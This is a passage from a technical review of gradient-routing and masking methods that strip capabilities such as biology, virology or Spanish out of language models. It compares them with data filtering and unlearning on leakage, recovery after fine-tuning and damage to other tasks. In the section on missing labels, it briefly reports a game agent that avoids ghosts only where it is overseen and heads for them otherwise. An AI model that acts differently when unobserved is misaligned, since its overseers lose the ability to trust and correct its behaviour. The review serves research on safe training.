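Shilov and colleagues did not test SGTM's gradient mask without its forward mask, so the comparison can't show how much each mask contributes to SGTM's lead.

They did, however, loosen the gradient mask. Letting biology articles update the down-projections and the attention output projections left more biology in the core. So did a still looser variant, Joint Attention, which also lets those articles update all the attention heads and protects only the weights that lead into the core's hidden neurons. Joint Attention had a lower final loss on retained subjects than full SGTM, but its trade-off was worse than that of SGTM and both filters. These two results are the best evidence in the comparison that the gradient mask reduces leakage.

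Shilov and colleagues compare Joint Attention to the memorisation sinks of Ghosal and colleagues. Both methods reserve neurons in similar places, but Joint Attention blocks updates from labelled forget data to the core's hidden neurons, whereas the shared neurons in a network with sinks learn from every story. The result for Joint Attention is therefore weak evidence of how well memorisation sinks would remove biology.

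### Varying GRAM's gradient mask

Roland and colleagues studied GRAM's gradient mask on children's stories, using a model with 26 million parameters. Four of the 48 topics had their own modules. The researchers varied $p_{as}$, the probability that a batch on one of these topics also updates the core, from 0 to 1, with three training runs per value. They kept the core robustness $p_{cr}$ at 0.5, so each module always ran on about an eighth of the general batches.

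At $p_{as} = 1$, every batch updates all the parts that run, so there is no gradient mask, only a forward mask that drops each module on most other data. At $p_{as} = 0$, the core never learns from a batch on the four topics. The table gives compute ratios for both extremes, for GRAM's usual setting on these stories, and for the filtered models. Roland and colleagues call general stories "core" data and kept topics "retain" data.

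| Training | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, $p_{as} = 1$ (forward mask only) | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| GRAM, $p_{as} = 0.3$ | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, $p_{as} = 0$ | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

With only the forward mask, removal was weak. The ablated model scored 0.89 on the removed topics, well above the filtered models' 0.78. Fine-tuning for 75 steps on 128 text sequences per topic raised its score to 0.97, almost the same as the 0.98 that MaxEnt, the unlearning method, reached after fine-tuning. The core had evidently learned most of what it needed for these topics, even though a module was present to learn them too.

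Memorisation sinks also use a forward mask that lets the core learn from forget data, and they did better at isolating repeated stories. Late in training, the loss on these stories with the sinks removed began to rise, which suggests that the shared neurons were losing text they had memorised earlier. The core is less likely to lose a whole topic this way, because each new story about aliens reinforces what the core learned from previous ones.

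Closing the gradient mask lowered the score on removed topics from 0.89 to 0.69, but not all of this drop came from better separation, because the model also got worse at everything else. The filtered models provide a baseline without leakage, since they never trained on stories about the removed topics. They scored 0.78 on those topics, so the first 0.11 of GRAM's drop can count as reduced leakage. GRAM fell another 0.09 below that baseline, probably because its core was weaker. With the mask closed, it scored 0.90 on general stories, compared with 0.96 for filtering.

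The scores after fine-tuning divide in much the same way. They fell by 0.10, from 0.97 to the filtered models' 0.87, and then by another 0.09 to 0.78. About half of the improvement in removal therefore seems to come from better separation and half from a weaker model. This is a rough estimate, because the core was already weakening slightly before GRAM reached the filtered models' score. If the weakening is instead measured on general stories, where the score fell by 0.07, better separation would account for somewhat more, 0.13 of the 0.20.

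The difference between kept and removed topics matters more to a developer who wants to offer versions with and without a capability. That gap grew only from 0.15 to 0.19, because the score on kept topics fell from 1.04 to 0.88. Without the gradient mask, the core and the module can both learn a topic. With a strict mask, the module has to learn all of the topic-specific content alone, and the core misses any general practice from those stories. The gap was also small after fine-tuning, at 0.07 without the mask and 0.10 with the strictest one.

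Setting $p_{as}$ to 0.3 gives most of the useful effect. It lowered the score on removed topics to about that of the filtered models, before and after fine-tuning, while general performance and performance on kept topics stayed close to theirs. Lowering $p_{as}$ from 0.3 to 0 reduced the score on removed topics by another 0.08, but reduced the score on kept topics by nearly as much. Roland and colleagues recommend values between 0.3 and 0.5.

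They also varied $p_{cr}$, which controls how often a module runs on general stories, while holding $p_{as}$ at 0.3. As $p_{cr}$ rose from 0 to 1, the score on removed topics fell from 0.77 to 0.71 before fine-tuning and from 0.90 to 0.83 after it. The gradient mask produced a larger change, and part of this smaller one again came from a weaker core. Within GRAM, leakage depends more on whether forget data can update the core than on how often the modules are off for general stories.

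### Recovering biology by fine-tuning

Shilov and colleagues also tested SGTM with the kind of fine-tuning that had quickly reversed the unlearning method RMU. The fine-tuning could change all the parameters and used text that was half biology, with about 260,000 biology tokens per step. The table shows how many steps each model needed to match the biology loss of the model trained on everything.

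| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM was as hard to reverse as the strict filter, and reversing it took seven times as many steps as reversing RMU. The training set contained only about 137 million biology tokens. Reversing SGTM took two thirds of that amount of biology text, and reversing RMU took about a tenth. The comparison tested only one configuration of RMU, which changed the feed-forward weights in three of the model's sixteen layers, but other researchers have also found that capabilities recover quickly after unlearning.

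SGTM could also have relearned biology slowly because it was a weaker model that took longer to learn anything. Its final loss on general subjects was slightly higher than that of the filtered models. To test this explanation, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models in the same way, choosing ones whose general loss was about the same as SGTM's or slightly higher. They used step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict filter.

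SGTM now took about as many steps as the weakly filtered model, so its small lead of 25 steps in the main test may have come from general weakness. But it still resisted fine-tuning about as well as a model that had never trained on articles labelled as biology, which general weakness alone doesn't explain. SGTM also kept a higher biology loss than the strictly filtered model for about the first 100 steps.

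Early in the run, SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, and then the two followed the same path. Shilov and colleagues suggest that SGTM had removed some biology knowledge only superficially, so that part came back easily. If so, SGTM's higher biology loss right after deletion exaggerates its advantage over the weak filter.

Damage from deleting the module could produce the same pattern. It did in the four-weight model, where fine-tuning on recipes was enough to repair the damage. Half of the fine-tuning text in the Wikipedia experiment was about other subjects, so it could have repaired similar damage in SGTM. Fine-tuning on non-biology text alone would help distinguish these explanations. If the biology loss still fell quickly, it would more likely be because fine-tuning had repaired the damaged core.

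Shilov and colleagues did not report the same test for Activation Masking or the original gradient routing, so these results do not show how easily the removed capability could be restored under either method. The closest evidence for a forward mask without a gradient mask is GRAM at $p_{as} = 1$, which recovered the capability almost completely. But that mask drops the module on retain data. The capability should be harder to restore in a core that never runs on labelled biology, much as in a filtered model.

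### Does a high loss mean that the knowledge is gone?

All these comparisons measure removal by the model's loss on forget text, which a few words with tiny probabilities can inflate. An ablated model might almost never predict "enzyme" in any context but retain information about where the word belongs.

The correction that Shilov and colleagues apply to the output scores adds one fixed number to the score of each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, whatever the context. If deletion has made "enzyme" too unlikely everywhere, a positive number can restore it. They chose the numbers to minimise

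$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + 100\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

where the two terms are the losses on forget and retain text. The large weight on the retain loss keeps the adjustment from improving biology at the expense of other subjects. They applied the same correction to the filtered models, using biology text that those models had not trained on.

The correction can fix a word's overall frequency but can't teach the model where to use the word, so a high loss after correction is better evidence of removal than a high raw loss. It still doesn't rule out suppression that depends on context. For example, fine-tuning undid RMU's scrambling of internal representations, which no fixed adjustment to the output scores could have done.

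Shilov and colleagues also looked at how the corrected losses were spread over individual tokens in biology articles. SGTM had more tokens with moderately high losses than the filtered models did, which rules out the possibility that its high average came only from extreme losses on a few tokens.

However, a general decline in the model's skill would also raise the loss on many tokens. The distribution doesn't show whether the higher losses fell on words such as "enzyme" or on ordinary words in biology articles. Roland and colleagues examined this more directly in example sentences for their 800-million-parameter model. In a sentence about a herpes virus, deleting GRAM's virology module mainly raised the loss on words such as "latency" and "viral", and barely changed it on grammatical words. Turning the module back on removed nearly all of the increase.

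These examples suggest that deletion affected the intended subject, but Roland and colleagues chose the sentences to illustrate the effect. The pattern is also weak evidence that the knowledge was removed from the core, because MaxEnt produced the same pattern and fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. The location of the errors can therefore show that a method affected the intended subject, but testing how easily the capability comes back requires fine-tuning.

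Even a reliable measure of prediction loss doesn't establish what someone could do with the model. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous knowledge. Anthropic notes that the evaluations of GRAM measured next-token prediction, not performance on real tasks. A user might also supply the missing information in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to this, as filtered models are, because deleting a model's knowledge of biology does not stop it from reasoning about a biology text in the prompt.

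## Why do the other tasks get worse after deletion, and what prevents it?

A model that loses its virology module may also get worse at medicine, at tax law or at everything. This has three possible causes, and each needs a different remedy. The core may depend on the module's output. Retained subjects may require some of the deleted knowledge, as medicine requires some virology. Or the masks may have made training less efficient, so that the model was already weak before the deletion.

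Measuring the loss on retained text before and after deletion helps to separate these causes:

$$\ell_{\text{ablated}} - \ell_{\text{baseline}} = \underbrace{(\ell_{\text{complete}} - \ell_{\text{baseline}})}_{\text{present before deletion}} + \underbrace{(\ell_{\text{ablated}} - \ell_{\text{complete}})}_{\text{caused by deletion}}$$

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data with the same compute. If the complete model, with its module still in place, is already worse than the baseline, training was inefficient. Any further rise in loss after deletion comes from dependence on the module or from overlap between the subjects. A filtered model helps to tell these two apart, because it has no module to depend on but can still do worse because of overlap. Brief fine-tuning on retained text also helps, because a few steps can repair dependence but are too few to reteach a subject.

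### A module that ran on every text

The clearest case of dependence is a model with 0.7 billion parameters that Cloud and colleagues trained in 2024. They routed 20 tokens associated with virology, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 feed-forward neurons in each of the first eight layers. They masked only the gradients, so these neurons ran on every text. After training, they deleted the neurons and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary web text for 32 steps to repair the damage. They then trained it for up to 20 steps on two virology texts to see how much of the capability came back.

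| Loss on | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Virology, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |

Deletion hurt the model's predictions on web text more than on virology. Its typical probability for the correct next token fell from 5.4% to 0.8% on web text and from 7.5% to 1.4% on virology. Deletion had badly damaged the model overall without making it particularly weak in virology.

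The repair removed 98% of the damage on web text. Since 32 steps can't teach a model general language, nearly all of that damage must have come from dependence. Most of the initial rise on virology was probably general damage too, because nine tenths of it disappeared by the end, and two virology texts can hardly have taught the model that much. The final increases of 0.182 on virology and 0.032 on web text are therefore better evidence of removal than the initial ones. They show that the deletion affected virology more, but without a filtered model of the same size for comparison, it is hard to know whether 0.182 is a lot.

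In the children's-story experiment, deletion by itself hardly harmed the control model trained without routing. With routing, the loss on retained stories rose as the researchers routed more data.

Cloud and colleagues suspect an "internal tug of war" between the original neurons and the added ones. The gradient for a token's output score shows how this could arise:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

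Here $z_k$ is the score of token $k$, $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives it, and $y_k$ is 1 if it is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Training therefore lowers the score of "virus" a little wherever another word comes next, and raises it a lot where "virus" comes next. In an ordinary model, these changes balance. If a mask stops the original neurons from learning at the positions where "virus" comes next, they only learn to lower its score, and the module has to compensate by raising it. Deleting the module removes that compensation, so the score of "virus" ends up too low.

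This could explain why the routed words became improbable, but not the rest of the damage. The loss on virology rose almost as much when the routed tokens were excluded, and those tokens are presumably rare in ordinary web text. A broader explanation is that the core learns to cancel whatever the module contributes on retained texts, as it did in the four-weight model.

Samples from the children's-story models also show damage beyond the removed subject. Given a prompt about a big oak tree, a model trained without stories about trees or forests continued fluently, though it turned the oak into a character named Bob who goes to a shop for thread. The ablated model wrote "So one day it got a yummy." Missing knowledge about trees doesn't explain this broken sentence, because the retained stories contain plenty of correct grammar.

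### How often a module should run on general text

Training the core without the module some of the time can keep the core from depending on it, so the core needs no repair after deletion. Roland and colleagues varied GRAM's $p_{cr}$, the probability that a general batch runs with a module on, from 0 to 1 on the children's stories. They measured the compute ratio on general stories with all modules deleted, and again with one module active.

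At $p_{cr} = 0$, the core scored 0.98 with the modules deleted and 0.87 with one active. Deletion did no harm because the core had learned general stories on its own. Leaving a module in place did, because a module trained only on stories about aliens, for example, adds output that was absent when the core trained on other stories. A developer who sold access to the virology module would be giving those customers a worse model for everything else.

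At $p_{cr} = 1$, the score with all modules deleted fell to 0.79. Every general batch ran with one of the four modules, so the core never trained on general stories without a module. Choosing the module at random kept the core from relying on any one of them, but it could still rely on what all four had in common. If the four-weight model had four such modules and trained only on recipes, the core would learn four fifths of the ordinary language, and every module would learn the same remaining fifth.

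Both scores were about 0.93 for $p_{cr}$ between 0.4 and 0.8. At 0.8, only a fifth of the general batches run without a module, and that was evidently enough to prevent dependence. The sharp fall comes somewhere between 0.8 and 1. In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM's module was off for only 10% of the non-biology text, which corresponds to a $p_{cr}$ of 0.9. The two methods differ in other ways, but this makes it doubtful that 10% was enough to prevent dependence.

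Raising $p_{cr}$ from 0 to 1 also made the model worse on kept topics, lowering the compute ratio from 1.05 to 0.92. Each module has only 192 hidden neurons per layer, and training it on general stories leaves it less specialised in its own topic. Roland and colleagues recommend values of $p_{cr}$ between 0.2 and 0.5.

They used 0.2 for the 800-million-parameter model and tested it for dependence by turning one module up gradually:

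$$h = f_{\text{core}}(x) + t\, f_i(x)$$

As the weight $t$ rose from 0 to 1, performance on the module's own subject rose steadily, reaching a compute ratio of 0.98 in virology. The ratio on general text stayed at about 1 for all four modules. The core therefore didn't depend on any of the modules for general text, and none of them made its performance there worse. The general-text ratio was also flat with LoRA adapters, but the core finishes training before those adapters exist, so it can't learn to depend on them.

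### What the masks cost in training

A gradient mask uses compute less efficiently. When a virology batch is allowed to update only the module, it still runs through the whole network, but the core learns nothing from it. A forward mask that drops the core avoids much of this computation, but the module must then learn everything from its own small share of the data.

Roland and colleagues compared six methods on the children's stories. One of them, FT-Full, trains a core on general stories and then fine-tunes a separate copy of the whole model for each topic. The table gives mean compute ratios over three runs, with 90% confidence intervals.

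| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 0.86 ± 0.02 |
| Filtering | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.01 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.02 |
| FT-Full | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 0.81 ± 0.01 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 ± 0.07 | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
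| DEMix | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 0.18 ± 0.09 | 0.26 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.04 |

On general stories, GRAM scored 0.02 below filtering, which is within the uncertainty. Part of this gap may come from the size of GRAM's core, which has 1,856 hidden neurons per layer, compared with 2,048 in the filtered models. The core is smaller because the researchers counted one active module towards the same total. The two fine-tuning methods did worse on general stories because they use part of a fixed amount of compute on the separate topics, which leaves less for the core.

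SGTM lost more performance in the bilingual experiment. Its core and a filtered model learned from the same English stories, but after deletion SGTM's English was only about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training. Missing English data therefore can't explain the gap. Either the core depended on the module, or the module had learned some of the English instead of the core.

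DEMix did far worse than every other method, which Roland and colleagues attribute to each expert having to learn basic language for itself. This is weak evidence against forward masks in general. GRAM with its gradient mask fully open also uses only a forward mask, but it stayed close to the baseline on general stories and kept topics. Adding a shared expert to Wang and Lei's all-or-nothing network restored most of its accuracy on images. DEMix lacks a large shared part, but a developer can combine one with a forward mask.

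The score of 0.25 on general stories may also reflect how the researchers averaged it. For the other methods, the score is a mean over five versions of the model, one without any special topic and four that each keep one. In those four, GRAM runs a general story through the core and the kept module together. But Roland and colleagues say that DEMix can't run several experts at once, and they label its text samples as coming from either the core expert or an auxiliary expert alone. If those four versions of DEMix ran general stories through the kept topic's expert alone, four of the five averaged scores came from experts that had never trained on general stories.

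An average of 0.25 could then come from, say, 0.85 for the general expert and 0.10 for each of the others. This is only a possibility, since the paper doesn't explain how the DEMix average was calculated, but it would explain why an expert trained on 44 of the 48 topics appears so weak. Blending experts, as the original DEMix could, would also have helped the small experts.

### Subjects close to the removed one

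Better masks can't prevent all of the harm to other tasks, because some of it comes from knowledge the capabilities share. Cloud and colleagues note that removing one capability may necessarily harm others that share knowledge with it, and they claim only that gradient routing may offer a better trade-off.

The Wikipedia experiment shows roughly how large this effect is. Shilov and colleagues converted each model's final losses into compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less compute than the baseline used. A negative penalty means the model did better than the baseline.

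| Method | General subjects | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, after deletion | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% |

The paper also reports SGTM's penalty on general subjects as 6%. Either figure is close to what we would expect from the gradient mask alone, because biology articles make up 3.7% of the text and take as much compute as any other article, but the core learns nothing from them.

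The filtered models did better than the baseline on general subjects because they trained for the same number of steps, all on the remaining text. The weak filter's estimated gain of 10% seems too large for this explanation alone, since replacing 3.7% of the text gives a model only about 4% more of everything else. Some of the excess may come from no longer having to learn biology, and some from error in the conversion, which extrapolates here beyond the largest ordinary model.

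On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the weak filter had a penalty of 7% even though it removed no articles with those labels. It had no module, so the harm must come from overlap, since models also learn some medicine from biology articles. That harm is probably greater than 7%, because the same filter gained 10% on general subjects. The strict filter's penalty was 67% because that model never saw the articles on these subjects.

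SGTM trained on all those articles and still had a penalty of 38%. It did 33 percentage points worse on subjects near biology than on general subjects, while the weak filter did 17 points worse. As a rough estimate, the kind of overlap that affects any model trained without biology articles explains about half of SGTM's extra loss on the subjects near biology.

There are two plausible explanations for the other half. The module may have absorbed biology from articles labelled as medicine, in which case deleting it removed knowledge that the weakly filtered model kept. SGTM's higher penalty on biology fits this explanation. Alternatively, the core may have depended on the module when processing medical articles. The module ran on about 90% of them, and neurons trained on biology probably contribute more to an article on kidney disease than to one on football.

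Brief fine-tuning on medical articles with little biology in them would help distinguish between these explanations. If dependence is the cause, switching the module off more often for medical articles should reduce the damage. If the knowledge is gone, the developer has to accept the loss or choose a narrower subject to remove.

Looser masks can reduce the penalty during training. Shilov and colleagues tested a version of SGTM with 256 hidden neurons per layer in the module instead of 64. It also let biology articles update the embeddings and the feed-forward down-projections, and switched the module off for 25% of general articles. Before deletion, this model had a penalty of 30% on biology, compared with 85% for the standard version. Its penalty on the subjects near biology was 3%, and it did 1% better than the baseline on general subjects. Because the researchers changed several settings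 at once, it isn't clear which helped most. The looser mask also weakened removal, since the penalty on biology after deletion was 88% instead of 99%.

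## What happens when some of the data carries no label?

A classifier that sorts billions of documents will miss some of the virology. Filtering leaves those documents in the training set, so the model learns from them. Gradient masking has the same weakness, because it keeps a virology text from updating the core only if the text is labelled correctly. Yet in experiments with missing labels, gradient routing removed more of the capability than filtering did. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, the tendency of a module that has already specialised on labelled data to take in most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled data.

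### How absorption works

Absorption starts with the labelled virology texts, which train the module to develop features that help predict virology in general. When an unlabelled virology text comes up, the module runs on it too, and the same features improve the prediction. This leaves little error, so the core gets only a small update and doesn't learn the features again. The unlabelled text also updates the module, so absorption may strengthen the features that cause it.

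The module has to be on for this to work, as the four-weight model shows. Suppose training on labelled texts has finished, so the core outputs 1 on every text and the module adds 2 on virology. The next text is an unlabelled one about virology, with a correct output of 3. With the module on, the error is 0 and no weights change. If the module is off, the model outputs only 1, so the error is 2 and training changes the core to correct all of it.

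If training continues on unlabeled virology texts with the module off, knowledge of virology moves into the core, as it did when training dropped the module at random. This happens even if only a small share of the virology texts lack labels.

An error of exactly 0 assumes that the module finished learning before the first unlabelled text came up. In real training, labelled and unlabelled texts are mixed from the start, and early on the module can't yet predict virology. Suppose a share $q$ of the virology texts has no label, and these texts update both the core and the module. They act like the virology batches that GRAM lets through to the core, so the core's excess output on virology is again $2q/(1+q)$, which is 0.33 when 20% of the texts are unlabelled and 0.67 when half are. With filtering, or with the module turned off on unlabelled texts, the excess eventually reaches 2.

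The methods differ in what they do with a forget text that has no label:

| Method | Module | What learns from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | None | Whole model |
| DEMix | Off | General expert and shared layers |
| Expand, Route, Ablate | On | Core and module |
| SGTM | On | Core and module |
| GRAM | All modules on | Core and all modules |

SGTM switches the module off only for texts that a classifier classifies as harmless with high confidence. If a virology text got into that group by mistake, the core would have to predict it without the module and would learn from the whole prediction error. SGTM therefore keeps the module on for doubtful texts. As a result, fewer texts train the core to work alone, which makes it more likely to depend on the module.

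### Children's stories with missing labels

Cloud and colleagues tested this with their 28-million-parameter model, using stories that mention trees or forests as the forget stories. These made up 20% of the 400,000 training stories. The researchers labelled only some of them and treated the rest as retain stories. If half the labels were missing, a filter would remove 40,000 forget stories and leave 40,000 in the training set, where they would make up about one story in nine.

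They compared Expand, Route, Ablate with filtering, the unlearning method RMU, and a version of DEMix with one expert for forget stories and one for all others. They measured how much each method raised the forget loss, both directly after removal and after retraining on 64 forget stories. They trained at least five models per setting.

Whenever some labels were missing, gradient routing raised the forget loss more than any other method, both before and after retraining. The result after retraining is the stronger evidence, because retraining should repair much of the general damage from deletion.

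DEMix removed nothing unless every forget story had a label. At every lower level of labelling, deleting the forget expert improved the model's predictions on forget stories. The other expert had trained on all the retain stories and the unlabelled forget stories, so it was better at forget stories than the forget expert was. Training the forget expert did not prevent this, because the other expert could never use the forget expert's features.

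With complete labels, gradient routing no longer performed best. RMU produced the highest forget loss at first, but retraining reversed most of the increase. Filtering was the most resistant to retraining. After retraining, gradient routing did about as well as RMU when adjusted for its weaker general performance. Applying RMU after gradient routing worked better than either method alone.

The loss on retain stories rose with the amount of data routed, so gradient routing hurt performance on those stories most when the labels were complete. Filtering also removed the capability more robustly in that case. In this comparison, gradient routing is the better choice only when a developer expects to miss some of the forget data and can accept a weaker model.

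### Labels that are missing in a pattern

In that experiment, the unlabelled stories were a random sample of the forget stories, so they closely resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual texts, such as a virology discussion that avoids technical terms. Features learned from labelled texts may help less with these, which would leave more of the error for the core to reduce. The virology model that routed only 20 tokens gives some evidence that routing can affect more than the labelled tokens, since its loss on virology text also rose when those tokens were excluded.

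In a harder test, Cloud and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding its actions, to train an agent in a small game on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent was supposed to reach a square with a diamond and avoid one with a ghost. The training program could identify which of the two the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight. Otherwise it registered only that the agent had reached one of them. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave differently where there was none.

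The network had one expert for diamonds, one for ghosts and a gate that set the weight of each. Reaching either a diamond square or a ghost square earned a reward. When the square was under oversight, a gradient mask let only the matching expert learn, and an extra loss term trained the gate to favour that expert. Without oversight, both experts and the gate learned normally. After training, the researchers fixed the gate so that only the diamond expert ran.

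This agent performed fairly well even when only 1% of the squares were under oversight. At 5%, it did about as well as two simpler methods did with six times as much oversight. One trained only on episodes with a known outcome and failed to learn the best route whenever oversight was below 40%. The other used every episode but penalised ghosts only when it could identify them. Its agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to head for nearby ones otherwise.

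The gradient mask was not enough by itself. With the gate fixed at equal weights, the experts specialised early in training, but on average the specialisation faded. The diamond expert also still walked into a ghost that lay on the shortest path to the diamond, because it was trained to find diamonds and had no particular reason to go around ghosts. Deleting the ghost expert therefore stopped the agent from pursuing ghosts but didn't teach it to avoid them.

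### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues studied missing labels with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They had another language model translate the English stories into Spanish, so they knew the language of every story and could choose how many labels to withhold. The Spanish stories were the forget data and made up about 718 million of the 1.2 billion training tokens. The module had 64 of the 2,048 hidden neurons in each layer and one of the 32 attention heads.

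With filtering, the Spanish loss dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few stories, but it fell much more slowly with SGTM. SGTM also beat the original form of gradient routing at every level of labelling tested, with a higher loss on Spanish and a lower loss on English.

At 1% unlabelled Spanish, SGTM ended with almost the same Spanish loss as a model trained with a perfect filter. Its Spanish loss was higher than that of a model trained with a filter that missed 1%, but its English was also worse, so part of the difference in Spanish could have come from general weakness. When the researchers compared these two models at points in training where their English loss was the same, SGTM still had the higher Spanish loss.

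They also simulated classifiers that made both kinds of error, missing Spanish stories and labelling English ones as Spanish. SGTM had a clearly higher Spanish loss than filtering at most settings, except when the classifier caught every Spanish story. Its advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them. Filtering had the lower English loss at most settings, especially with accurate classifiers. A developer with a nearly perfect classifier who chose SGTM over filtering would therefore remove less additional Spanish ability and give up more English performance.

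In these simulations, no Spanish story ever ran through the core alone, because the stories that ran without the module always came from a sample known to be English. A real classifier would sometimes confidently label a Spanish story as English, and the simulations didn't test this error, which should do SGTM the most harm.

### How much reaches the core

Shilov and colleagues used their leakage rate to measure how much the core learned from unlabelled Spanish. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. The leakage rate is the amount of Spanish an ordinary model needs to match the ablated model, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the SGTM run.

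Filtering has a leakage rate of 1 by definition, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on everything the filter missed. SGTM's rate was about 0.007 with 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, and at 64 million parameters it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% unlabelled. At a rate of 0.02, 287 million unlabelled tokens would have improved the core's Spanish no more than about 6 million do in ordinary training.

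These rates may be somewhat too low because the researchers measured them using raw losses, without correcting for words that deletion has made too improbable everywhere. Any general damage to the core would also raise its Spanish loss, making it look as if it had learned less Spanish than it had.

The leakage rate fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The module kept the same number of neurons and heads, so it took up a smaller share of each larger network. Shilov and colleagues find the trend encouraging for much larger models. They contrast it with data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Research on poisoning found that the number of examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew.

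That contrast compares a rate with a number of examples, so it is less clear than it seems. The largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so at the same percentage it had about eight times as many unlabelled Spanish tokens. The core would learn less Spanish in total only if the rate fell by more than a factor of eight.

Longer training could also explain part of the trend. Most leakage probably happens early, before the module has specialised, and that phase makes up a smaller part of a longer run. Training models of one size for different lengths of time would show how much of the effect comes from size.

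### Where the updates go

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. They took a model trained with perfect labels, ran test stories through it without any masks, and measured how strongly each story would update the module and the core. The two differ greatly in size, so they divided the length of each gradient by the length of the corresponding parameter vector:

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}$$

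On this relative measure, Spanish stories updated the module more than the core, and English stories updated the core more than the module. The module also got much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. This supports the idea that unlabelled Spanish mostly trains the module once the module has specialised.

The core's own gradients fit less well with the idea that the module left little error on Spanish. If it did, Spanish stories should produce clearly smaller updates to the core than English ones, but the updates were almost as large. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Updates from different stories can point in different directions and largely cancel out over many steps, and you can't tell whether they do from the size of a single story's gradient.

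The measurement also came from a finished model trained without any unlabelled Spanish. It shows how unlabelled Spanish stories would affect a module that has already specialised, but not how well a module specialises when labels are missing from the start.

### GRAM with half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a 400-million-parameter model, including half the general text. GRAM's usual rule for general text would have left the virology module off for about 95% of the unlabelled virology, so they ran and trained the core and all four modules on every unlabelled batch. Filtering and FT-LoRA treated unlabelled data as general text.

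GRAM also needed much smaller modules to perform well in this setting. In the usual 400-million-parameter version, the core's feed-forward part is as large as the baseline's, and each module is about a tenth of that size. Here the core's part had 95% of the baseline's size and each module 1.25%, or roughly 60 hidden neurons per layer instead of 512. The paper doesn't explain why smaller modules helped. At these sizes, the core and all four modules together are exactly as large as the baseline's feed-forward part, so unlabelled batches take no extra compute.

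With all four modules deleted, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, averaged over three runs. Filtering and FT-LoRA both scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96, slightly below the other methods' 0.99. The researchers tested only this version of the model, so it is unclear how well such small modules would preserve a subject a developer wanted to keep.

A filtered model with perfect labels scored 0.92 on general text, below all the models with missing labels. Roland and colleagues think the other models benefited from learning from the specialised subjects. But the unlabelled half of those subjects adds only about 0.5% to the general text, which seems too little to explain a gain of 0.04 to 0.07.

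GRAM's low score on the removed subjects is surprising, because its core trained on more virology than the filtered model did. Both trained on the unlabelled half, but about half of the labelled virology batches also updated GRAM's core. The amount of virology in training therefore can't explain why GRAM removed more, so the modules must have made the difference, through absorption or in some other way.

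Roland and colleagues suggest absorption as the cause but have not tested this directly. The core's dependence on the modules could produce a similar result. About 40% of the general text ran through the core alone, but virology always ran with at least one module on, so the core may have learned some virology in a form that works only together with the modules' output. Deleting the modules would then make the core worse at virology while barely affecting its performance on general text.

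Brief fine-tuning on virology would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper describes no such test for these models. In the experiment with children's stories, gradient routing still outperformed filtering after retraining on forget stories, so dependence alone is unlikely to explain that result.

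## Do the combined methods hold up with larger models and several modules?

Most of the experiments described so far used models with fewer than 300 million parameters, and many used children's stories. Commercial language models are far larger, and children's stories are a poor substitute for technical text such as virology papers. Roland and colleagues therefore also trained GRAM on scientific papers and program code, with 800 million parameters in the main experiment and up to five billion in further runs.

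### Four technical subjects

The 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general data. About 83% was educational web text, 15% was program code without any Lisp, and 1% was general scientific papers from the online archive arXiv. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp each added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general papers served as a control. Without them, a filtered model might do badly on technical papers partly because its training data had no examples of how a scientific paper is laid out.

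Each method had to produce five versions of the model: one with none of the four subjects and four that each kept just one subject. Filtering trained every version from scratch, while the other methods had to produce all five with the compute of a single training run. The table gives the compute ratios from Roland and colleagues' project page, averaged over the five versions, with 90% confidence intervals from three runs.

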